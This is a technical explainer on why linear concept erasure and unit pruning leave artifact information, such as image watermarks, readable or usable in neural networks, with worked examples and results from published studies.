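# Why artifact information survives linear projection and unit pruning in neural networks

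## Artifacts, the two repairs, and what "removed" can mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels on example pictures, so it can learn to use anything in the pictures that helps predict the label. An *artifact* is an input feature that correlates with a class in the training data but is not a valid reason for assigning that class. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses an artifact and fails when the correlation breaks. In medicine, the artifact may be a watermark from a scanning device or the color of one laboratory's stain, and a classifier that relies on it can still do well on test pictures from the same hospitals.

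Developers who find a shortcut in a trained classifier often want to repair the classifier without retraining it from scratch. Two repairs take little compute. Linear projection deletes a direction from the network's internal values, and unit pruning switches off individual units. After either repair, the claim that the artifact is gone can mean at least four different things, some of which can be true while others are false.

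### A classifier that learned a watermark

ImageNet is a large public collection of photographs in a thousand classes, one of which is "carton". *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) reports that many training pictures in that class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.) According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), the copy of VGG16 that comes with the PyTorch software library, an image classifier with sixteen layers of trained weights, uses these characters to predict "carton".

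Each layer of such a network takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list. The list a layer computes for one picture is its *activation*, written h, and each entry is the output of one *unit*, or neuron. In convolutional layers, which apply the same detectors at every position of the picture, a unit usually means a channel, meaning one detector with its whole map of responses. Researchers often reduce this map to its average or maximum. Many layers end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Cutting the network at any layer gives a feature extractor below the cut and a head above it.

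In VGG16, everything the head receives has passed through the layer at the cut. Many other networks have *residual connections*, or skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the block computes F(h), the next block receives h + F(h), so information in h can bypass F unchanged.

Suppose pasting the watermark onto a picture moves the activation h by roughly the same vector, whatever the picture shows. A vector v of length one along that shift is called a *concept direction*, or concept activation vector (CAV), and the dot product h·v is the activation's component along it. The classic way to find v is to train a linear classifier to distinguish activations of pictures with the watermark from those without it, and take the classifier's weights. Such a classifier is a *probe*, a separate predictor trained to read a feature from activations.

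A probe's weights are not always a good estimate of the shift. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) stress in *From Hope to Safety* that noise in the activations also affects the weights, so the direction that best separates two clouds of points need not point from one cloud to the other. They prefer a direction computed from the covariance between the activations and the watermark label. When the label only records whether the watermark is present, this direction is the difference between the two mean activations, up to scale. Delzer and Bender (2026) add in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that all the pictures should come from one class, because otherwise v will mix "watermark" with "carton".

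A model that relies on a shortcut can still have high ordinary accuracy. The shortcut can be detected by sorting the pictures into groups, one for each combination of class and artifact, and measuring accuracy on the worst group. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sets out this method formally. Suppose a test set has 480 cartons with the watermark, 20 cartons without it, 480 other objects without it and 20 other objects with it. A rule that answers "carton" exactly when there is a watermark gets 960 of the 1,000 pictures right, but gets all 40 pictures in the two small groups wrong. Its average accuracy is 96%, and its *worst-group accuracy* is 0%.

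### Projection and pruning

Plain projection subtracts from the activation its component along v:

h' = h − (h·v)v

Because v has length one, h'·v is zero for every picture. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

Zero may be an odd value for that component, though. Clean pictures can have an average component well away from zero, and training has fitted the head to it. Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), the method that Anders and colleagues introduced, therefore sets the component to its mean over artifact-free pictures. If z is the mean activation of those pictures, then

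h' = h − (h·v)v + (z·v)v

and h'·v equals z·v for every picture. The edit goes into the network as an extra layer between the extractor and the head, and the basic method needs no retraining.

A layer with two units can show the difference between plain projection and P-ClArC. Suppose a clean picture has the activation (2, 1), which is also the mean of the clean pictures, and the watermark adds (3, 4). The watermarked picture then has the activation (5, 5), the concept direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), and the components along v are 2 for the clean picture and 7 for the watermarked one. Plain projection sends both versions to (0.8, −0.6), while P-ClArC sends both to (2, 1). The watermark no longer makes a difference in either case, but a unit that ends in a ReLU never produces −0.6, so after plain projection the head receives input unlike anything in its training.

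P-ClArC and plain projection leave the same information available to a newly trained linear probe. The two edits differ by the vector (z·v)v, which is the same for every picture, and the probe can absorb a fixed shift in its constant term. P-ClArC's advantage lies in the predictions the existing head makes from the edited activations.

P-ClArC rests on two assumptions, which Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, spell out. Adding the artifact to a picture must raise the component along v, and every other concept must lie at right angles to v. If the second assumption holds, clean pictures all have about the same component and pass through nearly unchanged. Bareeva and colleagues think that real networks rarely meet these conditions, in which case the edit also distorts features that the classifier needs. They also give the version for several artifacts. With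 the concept directions as the columns of a matrix V, it is

h' = h − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(h − z)

where z is now the mean over pictures free of all the artifacts. This fixes the activation's component in the whole subspace that the directions span.

*Unit pruning* goes through the activation entry by entry. It multiplies h by a mask m of zeros and ones:

h' = m ⊙ h

where ⊙ stands for multiplication of matching entries. Ameen and Vadera (2026), in *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits*, who prune in order to make networks smaller, use such a mask to try out the loss of a unit. Once they have settled on the units to drop, they delete each unit's incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weights. For the layers above, that is the same as leaving the mask on for good.

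To repair a shortcut, a developer picks units by their response to the artifact. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, do this for watermarks in ImageNet networks. Let A be the probability that a random watermarked picture gives a unit a higher output than a random clean one. The unit's score is the larger of A and 1 − A, so a unit that the watermark switches off ranks as high as one that it switches on. They leave out the highest-scoring units in the last feature layer and train a new final layer on the rest. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, instead multiply the outputs of suspect units by 1 − α, which prunes them only when α is 1.

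Pruning is plain projection with a restricted choice of directions. As Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) note in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, a single unit is a concept direction like any other. If eᵢ is the vector with a one in entry i and zeros elsewhere, subtracting (h·eᵢ)eᵢ sets entry i to zero and changes nothing else. Masking several units projects along several coordinate axes. The restriction matters in the two-unit layer above because the watermark's shift lies along neither axis. Masking the second unit leaves the clean picture at (2, 0) and the watermarked one at (5, 0), which are still easy to tell apart. Masking both units removes the watermark along with everything else in the layer.

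### Four claims

Suppose a developer applies one of these repairs to the carton classifier and reports that the watermark is gone. The report could mean any of the following:

1. **The old probe fails.** A given probe, trained before the edit, cannot tell watermarked from clean pictures by their edited activations.
2. **The watermark is unreadable.** No reader of a stated class can tell them apart, even one trained from scratch on the edited activations.
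3. **The watermark is unused.** Adding it to a picture, or taking it away, does not change the classifier's output.
4. **The watermark stays unused.** The output does not come to depend on it again under a stated kind and amount of further training.

If no probe in the stated class can read the watermark, the old probe must fail too, provided it belongs to that class. But the old probe can also fail while the watermark remains readable. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows this with a two-coordinate example. Let y be 1 for a watermarked picture and 0 for a clean one, and suppose the layer stores y twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe that reads the first coordinate has the direction (1, 0), and projecting it out leaves (0, y), as does pruning the first unit. The old probe now gives every picture the same answer, but a refitted probe can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. Whether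 the network still uses the watermark is a separate question, and the answer depends on which coordinate the head relied on. If it relied on the first, the edit breaks the shortcut, but if it relied on the second, the network still classifies watermarked objects as cartons.

A watermark can also remain readable when the network doesn't use it. In the simplest case, the head's weights cancel along v, so its output does not depend on the watermark, but the old probe still detects it as accurately as before. Another case is a unit in the head that computes ReLU(s + b), where the score s is 3 for a watermarked picture and 1 for a clean one. With the bias b at −5, the output is zero for both. Resetting b to 0 makes the outputs 3 and 1 again, so changing one number restores the dependence. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, analyze this mechanism and conclude that a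 silent output is insufficient evidence of forgetting. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) similarly distinguishes representations that a network merely suppresses from those it has lost.

A network can still use a watermark that is unreadable at one of its layers. In a network with skip connections, a developer may edit a block's output until no reader finds the watermark there, while the connection carries an untouched copy past the block to the layers above. If the readers are all linear probes, "unreadable" means only what researchers call linear guardedness. The layers above the edit are not linear, so they may still be able to use the watermark. If no reader of any kind can find the watermark in the edited activations, and every route to the output runs through them, the output cannot vary systematically with the watermark.

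Any test of readability also needs pictures in which watermark and class are independent. In the training data they are correlated, so a probe can predict the watermark by detecting the carton, and every activation useful for detecting cartons would seem to contain the watermark. Bykov and colleagues avoid this by pasting random watermarks onto a fixed set of pictures, so that each picture occurs both with and without one.

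Further training can undo a repair that worked when it was made. Delzer and Bender warn that anyone who fine-tunes a network after P-ClArC must keep the layers below the projection frozen. Otherwise those layers may come to encode the watermark along a new direction, which the fixed v no longer matches. This could happen even to a watermark that was unreadable before, as long as using it lowers the loss on the new training pictures. If the watermark is equally common in every class of those pictures, using it doesn't lower the loss, and the network may leave it unused even though any fresh probe can find it.

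The projection formula by itself guarantees only one of the four claims, that the old probe fails, and only when v is that probe's own weight vector scaled to length one. Every edited activation then has the same component along v, so the probe's score is constant. If v comes from a difference of means, or if the repair is a mask, the old probe's failure has to be checked. The other three claims depend on how the network has encoded the watermark, what the later layers can compute and what training follows. We therefore need to ask which of the four claims each repair supports, at which layer and against which readers.

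## Why deleting the probe's direction leaves the artifact readable

In Jiang's example, h = (y, y) holds two copies of y. If a probe reads the first copy, projecting out the probe's direction leaves the second, which a refitted probe can still read. Most of Jiang's study measures whether the same thing happens in trained layers, which have hundreds of units.

### Refitting the probe in trained networks

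Jiang's networks process sequences of symbols. The main ones have four layers of 128 units each, and each network learns one of three tasks. In the parity task, the network outputs after every symbol of a binary string whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the permutation task, each symbol rearranges three objects, and the network tracks which of the six possible orders they are in. In the bracket task, called Dyck-2, the network outputs how deeply the brackets are nested, from 0 to 10. Jiang trained five kinds of network on each task: a Transformer, the state-space models Mamba and Mamba-2, and the recurrent networks LSTM and GRU. Each combination was trained from four random starting points, for a total of 60 networks.

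In each network, Jiang fitted a linear probe for the current answer, projected out its direction and fitted a new probe at the same layer. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. For example, accuracy stayed at 1.000 in a Transformer on Dyck-2 and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in a Mamba on parity. For tasks with more than two answers, a probe has several directions, and a refitted probe could still recover the answer after all of them were deleted at once.

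Jiang also used *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which fits a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. This removed most of the layer's directions. On parity, where the probe reads a single yes/no feature, INLP removed an average of 66 of 128 directions in Mamba-2 and 72 in Mamba. In the LSTMs, a probe still scored 86% after INLP had removed 100 directions, the limit Jiang set. On Dyck-2, every network reached that limit. Jiang also fine-tuned two small pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on parity and Dyck-2. Their layers have 768 units, and probes fell to chance within 256 directions in only 4 of 16 runs.

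Deleting these larger sets of directions from the running network greatly reduced its accuracy. Jiang measures the loss as the share of the network's accuracy above chance that the edit destroys. On parity and permutations, the loss was between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while deleting an equal number of random directions caused a loss of at most 3.9%. Deleting only the first probe's direction had caused a loss of less than 5%, which on its own would have made it seem that the networks hardly needed what the probe read. The tenth combination, Mamba on parity, had an average loss of 46%. In one of its four runs, INLP brought the probe to chance after 23 directions, and the network still solved the task as before.

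The random control is needed because deleting 100 of 128 directions does harm whatever they encode. On Dyck-2, the Transformer lost 59% of its accuracy above chance when 100 random directions were deleted. The comparison is clearer at 32 directions, where it lost 83% with INLP's directions deleted and 4% with random ones deleted. On parity, the pretrained models Pythia and Mamba lost 71% and 89% with INLP's directions deleted, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random ones, even though most of these erasures were incomplete.

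Jiang also warns that the probe and the edit must act on the same tensor, meaning the same array of numbers at the same point in the computation. This is easy to get wrong in code because a Mamba block returns its own output and the running sum from earlier blocks separately, and the activation after the block is their total. A probe fitted to the running sum alone reads the activation from one block too early, which differs from the correct one by a relative distance of 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end. The same mistake is possible in an image network with skip connections, because a block's output before the addition and the sum after it are different tensors.

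The exact counts probably do not carry over to watermarks. These networks were trained to output parity, so training strongly favored encoding it thoroughly, whereas an artifact is only one clue among others. But a refitted probe succeeds for a geometric reason that applies to any layer.

### The equal-means condition

A small edit can remove a feature even when a layer holds many copies of it. In the layer h = (y, y), projecting out (1, 1)/√2 turns every activation into (0, 0), which removes both copies. Projecting out (1, 0), the probe's direction in this case, removes only the first. One direction would be enough even with a hundred copies. Redundancy alone therefore doesn't explain why the feature survives, although Jiang suggests something like this for the pretrained models, whose wider layers "hold the target far more redundantly".

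The right direction to delete follows from a theorem about *linear guardedness*. A layer has this property for a feature if, under every convex loss function, no linear predictor of the feature achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess. One such loss is the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimizes. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that a layer has this property exactly when its mean activation is the same with and without the feature.

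Half of the proof shows that if the watermarked and unwatermarked pictures have the same mean activation, no linear predictor does better than a constant guess. A linear predictor's average score over each group equals its score at that group's mean activation. Because the loss is convex, replacing every score in a group with the group's average cannot raise the average loss. If the two means are equal, this replacement gives every picture the same score, which is a constant guess.

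Conversely, suppose the means differ by a vector δ. Adding a small weight vector εδ to the best constant guess under cross-entropy lowers the loss, to first order, by ε·p(1 − p)|δ|², where p is the share of pictures with the watermark. A linear predictor can therefore beat the constant guess.

The theorem covers convex losses, so it does not limit a linear classifier's accuracy. Suppose every clean picture has the value 0, while 90% of watermarked pictures have the value −1 and the other 10% have the value 9. Both means are 0, so logistic regression cannot achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction, yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of an evenly split set correctly.

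By the theorem, an edit that multiplies the activation by a matrix P, and perhaps adds a constant, gives linear guardedness exactly when Pδ = 0. Projecting out one direction v sends only multiples of v to zero, so it works only if v is parallel to δ. INLP works once δ lies in the span of the directions it has removed. A feature with K values needs at most K − 1 directions removed, so for a yes/no artifact, removing the mean difference is enough. One direction would therefore have been enough for parity on the data used to fit that direction.

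A probe's direction usually differs from the mean difference between classes because its weights also depend on the noise. Suppose a layer has two units with independent Gaussian noise, of variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second, and a watermark raises both by 2 on average. The mean difference is δ = (2, 2). The best linear probe divides each unit's shift by its noise variance, which gives w = (2, 0.5), so the less reliable second unit gets less weight. With equally many watermarked and clean pictures, this probe classifies 86.8% of them correctly.

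Projecting out w leaves only the component along (−1, 4)/√17. The two groups' means still differ by 6/√17 ≈ 1.46 along it, and each group has a standard deviation of √(65/17) ≈ 1.96. A refitted probe puts its threshold halfway between the means, about 0.37 standard deviations from each, and is right 64.5% of the time. Projecting out δ instead leaves the component along (1, −1)/√2, where the groups have the same distribution, and accuracy falls to 50%. A second round of INLP after removing w would also bring accuracy to 50%, but it would delete everything left in the layer.

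A probe may put weight on a unit that carries no information about the feature. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) analyze a layer with the activation (S + aN, N), where the sign of S is the label and N is independent noise. The mean difference lies along the first unit, but the least-squares probe has the direction (1, −a) because the second unit lets it subtract noise from the first. Iterative erasure stops after one direction if a is 0 and after two otherwise, even though the label and the information in the layer are the same in both cases.

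Jin and colleagues tested a layer of eight units with a target that needs two directions. INLP's count rose to eight under all 200 of the stretched coordinate systems they tried. INLP's counts in Jiang's networks therefore also depend on how the noise is arranged, so they are not counts of copies.

### Classifier-based and pattern-based CAVs

Developers who repair image classifiers face the same choice when they compute a concept activation vector (CAV). A classifier-based CAV consists of a probe's weights, most often those of a support vector machine (SVM). *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pattern-based CAV, which reverses the regression by predicting each unit's activation from the artifact label. This gives the covariance direction described earlier, which for a yes/no artifact is the mean difference. P-ClArC with a pattern-based CAV therefore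 satisfies Pδ = 0 at the edited layer, at least for the pictures used to compute the means. With an SVM's weights it generally doesn't, and a new linear probe can find the remaining difference.

Pahde and colleagues compared pattern-based and classifier-based CAVs on three image datasets. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in ISIC2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone-age dataset. The third dataset contained artificial birds whose class depends on a single body part. They could produce each picture with and without the feature, so they subtracted the two activations to get the true shift. The pattern-based CAV was closer to this shift in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 on all three datasets, but the classifier-based CAV was better at separating pictures with the feature from pictures without it.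 A developer who picks the CAV with the highest probe accuracy is therefore selecting for separation, when the property that matters is closeness to the true shift.

Differences in scale between units can make the gap much larger. If the artifact shifts a unit, multiplying that unit's values by 1,000 makes the true shift 1,000 times larger but shrinks the unit's weight in a logistic regression. Normalizing the units before fitting the probe only partly helps. Jiang found that converting the probe's weights back to the original scale can favor units that barely vary. For parity in the pretrained Mamba, the resulting direction had no more variance than a random one, so although deleting it lowered the network's performance by only 0.02%, this was not evidence about whether the network needed parity.

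### INLP, mean projection and LEACE compared

*Mean projection* projects out the mean difference directly. *Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE), the method of Belrose and colleagues, also makes the means equal, but changes the activations as little as possible on average. For a yes/no artifact whose layer has an invertible covariance matrix Σ, its formula reduces to

h' = h − δ · (w·(h − μ)) / (w·δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ

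where μ is the mean of all activations. LEACE thus uses both directions from the Gaussian example. The probe-like direction w determines how far to move each activation, and the mean difference δ determines which way.

In that example, an activation at the watermarked mean (2, 2) and one at the clean mean (0, 0) both move to (1, 1). The average squared change is 3.6, compared with 4.5 for mean projection with the overall mean added back.

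Whether this difference matters depends on what happens to the classifier head after the edit. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved that projections which send the same directions to zero give identical predictions after a linear classifier is refit without regularization on the edited activations. Mean projection and LEACE are then interchangeable. If the head stays frozen, as in basic P-ClArC, they generally give different predictions, and the smaller edit is more likely to leave the rest of the classifier intact.

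INLP is by far the least precise of the three methods. When Belrose and colleagues tried to remove information about 18 part-of-speech tags from the language model BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. Even after INLP, a probe could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) compared all three methods on BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Amnesic probing means removing a property from a running model and observing how the model's behavior changes. The researchers removed grammatical dependency labels (41 classes), fine word-class tags (45) and coarse ones (12), and compared each result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. Before any edit, the probes scored 76.8%, 90.0% and 92.4% respectively, and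 BERT predicted words with 94.1% accuracy.

| Property (majority guess) | Method | Directions removed | Probe accuracy after | Word prediction after | Word prediction after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels (11.4%) | INLP | 779 | 9.7% | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 14.3% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 14.3% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine tags (13.2%) | INLP | 765 | 10.8% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
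| | Mean projection | 45 | 16.7% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 16.3% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse tags (31.8%) | INLP | 240 | 33.9% | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 24.1% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 25.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For dependency labels and fine tags, INLP removed about 768 directions, which is the number of units in a layer of BERT's base version. Random deletion on that scale hurt word prediction even more than INLP did, so the damage can't be attributed to the missing property. Mean projection and LEACE, however, always hurt word prediction more than random deletion did. These two methods also left more information that the model could use. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the correct labels again, word prediction rose to about 97% for all three properties, compared with only 87% for dependency labels after INLP.

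### Directions fitted on one sample

In two of the three comparisons, probes still scored about three points above the majority guess after mean projection and LEACE. One likely reason is that the edit equalizes the means in the sample used to fit it, and the means in new data differ slightly.

A new probe can't detect the remaining artifact information if it is trained on the same pictures used to fit the edit. The edit makes the class means exactly equal on those pictures, so the probe's best weights are zero even if the layer still contains the information. Jin and colleagues call the resulting chance-level score an algebraic sanity check. They use three separate sets of pictures, one to fit the edit, one to train the new probe and one to test it.

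The error in the estimated direction can be large when artifact pictures are scarce. For example, a layer might have 512 units with independent noise of variance 1, and a watermark might shift the mean by a distance of 10, which makes it almost perfectly readable. If a developer estimates the mean difference from 100 watermarked and 100 clean pictures, the errors across the 512 units form a vector of length about 3.2, so the estimated direction is somewhat off. Projecting it out leaves about 3.0 of the true mean difference, and a probe trained on plenty of fresh pictures could still be right about 94% of the time. If the developer used 10,000 pictures of each kind for the estimate, the probe would be right about 56% of the time.

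He, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule for LEACE in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. For a strong feature, the squared length of the leftover mean difference grows with the ratio of units to pictures and hardly depends on the feature's strength. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues point out that outliers are a further risk for mean projection, because a few extreme activations can pull a group's mean away from most of the group.

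With enough data, the edit does generalize. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) applied a one-direction LEACE edit to a measure of a galaxy's spatial extent. At the edited layer, a linear probe explained 90% of the variance on held-out galaxies before the edit and, when refitted afterwards, essentially none.

### When the artifact goes with a class

The mean difference also depends on which pictures are in each mean. In the test set described earlier, half the pictures show cartons, and the watermark is on 96% of those and 4% of the rest. Suppose a carton moves the activation by (1, 0), the watermark moves it by (0, 1), and there is no noise. The watermarked pictures then have the mean (0.96, 1) and the clean ones (0.04, 0), so δ = (0.92, 1). The supposed watermark direction therefore includes most of the difference between cartons and other objects.

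Projecting out δ leaves only the combination h₁ − 0.92h₂, up to scale. Its value is 0.08 for a watermarked carton, 1 for a clean carton, −0.92 for a watermarked other object and 0 for a clean other object. Watermarked and clean pictures now both average 0.04, so the watermark is linearly guarded over the whole set. But among cartons alone it is still perfectly readable, since the value is 0.08 with the watermark and 1 without. The projection also nearly erases the difference between the two largest groups, watermarked cartons and clean other objects.

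If the developer computes the mean difference within each class, it is (0, 1), and projecting it out leaves h₁. The watermark then makes no difference to any picture's activation, and cartons remain easy to recognize. A probe on the whole set can still guess the watermark correctly 96% of the time, but only by recognizing cartons. He et al. proved that when artifact and class are correlated, no edit that keeps a linear class signal can make the mean activations with and without the artifact equal both overall and within every class. Equality within classes is more useful for repairing a shortcut, because it removes what the artifact adds to the evidence about the class.

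He and colleagues found the same problem in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so classifiers meant to detect the collapse are known to use the tube as a shortcut. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, the tube remained detectable within each diagnosis, even though an attack on the whole collection did worse at detecting tubes than a guess based on the diagnosis alone. Their variant of LEACE equalizes the means within each diagnosis, using at most two directions. It recovered most of the linear diagnostic performance lost to LEACE, but tubes remained about as detectable within diagnoses as after LEACE.

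To separate artifact information from class information, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, fit a logistic regression for each at the same time and require the two weight vectors to be at right angles. Their method projects out a direction only if it predicts the artifact better than the class, and repeats until it finds no more such directions. It gives up the guarantee of linear guardedness to keep class information.

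They tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset of water and land birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. The backgrounds matched in 90% of training images and 50% of test images. They edited the last layer of a ResNet50 image network and then fitted a new linear classifier. Worst-group accuracy was 72.4% without an edit, 71.8% after INLP, 61.1% after LEACE and 87.8% after joint subspace estimation. LEACE lowered accuracy where the carton example predicts. For one type of bird, accuracy on the usual background fell from 98.4% to 61.1%, while accuracy on the unusual background rose from 77.5% to 91.1%.

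Joint subspace estimation assumes that the artifact and class directions are orthogonal, and it works only as well as that assumption holds. On CelebA, where the class is hair color and the correlated attribute is sex, it raised worst-group accuracy from 55.3% to 74.4% at the same strength of correlation. This is a clear gain, but the model still misclassified about a quarter of the worst group.

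### The graded feature behind a yes/no label

Watermarks can be faint or strong, and a label that records only their presence loses this difference. Holstege and colleagues studied this difference in artificial data with 20 units. One unit held a graded artifact feature and another held a graded class feature, with a correlation ρ between them. Each feature had a noisy yes/no label that depended on it. After LEACE had removed information about the artifact label, linear regression could still partly reconstruct the graded artifact feature.

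However, they got this result because they ran the regression on test data without the correlation. If z₁ is the artifact feature and z₂ the class feature, the mean difference points along (1, ρ), and the edit keeps the combination ρz₁ − z₂. This combination is uncorrelated with z₁ in the training data, but in the test data it explains ρ²/(1 + ρ²) of the variance of z₁, which is 39% for ρ = 0.8. A probe refitted on those test data could also partly recover the yes/no label.

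A graded feature can also survive without any change in the data. Suppose half the pictures are clean, a quarter have a faint watermark of strength 1 and a quarter have a strong one of strength 2. One unit outputs the strength, h₁ = s, and another outputs h₂ = ReLU(s − 1), so the activations are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The mean difference between watermarked and clean pictures is (1.5, 0.5). Projecting it out leaves h₁ − 3h₂, up to scale, which is 0 for clean pictures, 1 for faint watermarks and −1 for strong ones. The watermarked pictures average 0, as the clean ones do, so the yes/no label is linearly guarded. A linear probe can still separate faint watermarks from strong ones, and a nonlinear probe that takes the absolute value can separate watermarked pictures from clean ones.

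## Nonlinear encodings that a linear guarantee does not cover

In the last example, a probe that took absolute values could find the watermark because the yes/no label did not record differences in its strength. A linearly guarded layer can also still encode a watermark that is simply present or absent, if the watermark changes how widely the activations spread but not their average.

### Equal means, unequal variances

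In a hypothetical layer, only one coordinate, x, responds to the watermark. On clean pictures x follows N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. On watermarked pictures it follows N(0, 9), so its standard deviation is 3. Half the pictures have the watermark.

Both means are 0, so the layer already has linear guardedness, and mean projection and LEACE would change nothing. Logistic regression gives x a weight of zero and classifies 50% of the pictures correctly. A better rule compares the two probability densities, which are equal where x² = (9/4) ln 3, or |x| ≈ 1.57, and labels a picture watermarked if |x| is above that value. This rule correctly classifies 60.0% of the watermarked pictures and 88.4% of the clean ones, or 74.2% overall.

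A nonlinear rule's accuracy rises quickly as more coordinates behave like x. With ten independent coordinates of this kind, a rule that sums their squares is right 99.0% of the time, while logistic regression stays at 50%. Networks can also compute such rules easily. ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so a head with one hidden layer needs only two hidden units to compute |x|.

The linear probe's 50% accuracy depends on how it is trained. A threshold chosen for accuracy, x above 1.57, gets 62.1% because it catches the watermarked pictures with large positive values. The theorem about convex losses doesn't rule this out. He et al. make a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a random watermarked picture gets a higher score than a random clean one. Here x has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. But in the earlier example, where clean pictures sat at 0, 90% of watermarked ones at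 −1 and the rest at 9, the AUROC is 0.1, or 0.9 with the sign of the score reversed, even though the means are equal.

### When a linear guarantee is enough

The best place for a linear edit is directly before a linear output layer, where no later hidden layer can compute |x|. Each class score is a weighted sum of the edited activations plus a constant, so its average is the same with and without the watermark.

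Belrose and colleagues generalize this argument. If no probe in a class that is expressive enough compared with the model can predict a feature from the activations, the model can't use the feature either. They also cite research describing networks as encoding features in linear subspaces, and suggest that erasure may not need fundamentally nonlinear methods.

But an output layer can still make different decisions for two groups with the same average score. Suppose the head predicts "carton" whenever x is above 1. The mean score is 0 for both clean and watermarked pictures, yet the head predicts "carton" for 15.9% of the clean ones and 36.9% of the watermarked ones. With a threshold of 0, both rates would be 50%, and with a threshold of −1, the watermark would lower the rate from 84.1% to 63.1%. So whether the edit has broken the shortcut depends on the head's threshold.

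*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows when a linear classifier's decisions can reveal an erased feature. A log-linear model turns linear scores into probabilities, as logistic regression does for two classes and softmax does for more. The paper proves that, for a yes/no feature and a two-class classifier, the decisions reveal no more about the feature than the guarded activations do.

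The proof uses a restricted family of predictors that can output only two probability values, so each prediction depends only on which side of a threshold an activation falls on. The theorem requires the activations to be guarded against this family, which in practice means that no linear threshold beats a constant guess. Equal means don't ensure this. In the example above, a threshold reaches 62.1%, so the theorem doesn't apply and the leak at a threshold of 1 doesn't contradict it.

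With more than two classes, the decisions can reveal the feature completely. Suppose the activations form four equally large clusters at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the watermark is present in the first and third. The activations with and without the watermark both have mean (0, 0), so the layer is linearly guarded. If the head has four classes whose weight vectors point at the four clusters, the highest-scoring class identifies the cluster and therefore whether the watermark is present. This works even though each score has the same average in both groups, because picking the highest score is nonlinear. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist whenever linear boundaries divide the activations into regions that each contain only one value of the feature.

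The result is about weights that someone could construct, which a trained head may not have. It still refutes the argument that a final linear layer must be safe because it is linear. The two-class theorem doesn't cover an ImageNet head, because that head picks the highest of a thousand scores.

### Kernel erasure and gradient-based projection

The four clusters and the unequal variances are artificial examples, but language models also encode some attributes in ways that linear edits miss. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) linearly erased gender from BERT's activations and from GloVe's fixed word vectors. A nonlinear classifier could still recover gender with over 99% accuracy.

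Researchers tried to extend linear erasure with kernels. A kernel is a similarity measure that corresponds to a dot product in a larger space of features. For a single variable x, a degree-2 polynomial kernel adds x² as a feature. In the variance example, x² averages 1 on clean pictures and 9 on watermarked ones, so the difference in spread becomes a difference in means, which a projection in the larger space can remove. The researchers trained the projection and a linear classifier in that space against each other, the classifier to detect the information being erased and the projection to prevent detection. A small neural network then mapped the result back to an ordinary activation.

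This protected gender against classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover it. For example, x might follow N(0, 1) on clean pictures and be either 1 or −1, with equal probability, on watermarked ones. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so neither x nor x² differs on average, but a classifier that checks whether |x| is exactly 1 still identifies every watermarked picture.

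Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, replaced the fixed kernel with a neural network. Their iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP) trains a nonlinear probe f whose score is positive on one side of its decision boundary and negative on the other. It then moves every activation toward that boundary:

h' = h − f(h)∇f(h) / |∇f(h)|²

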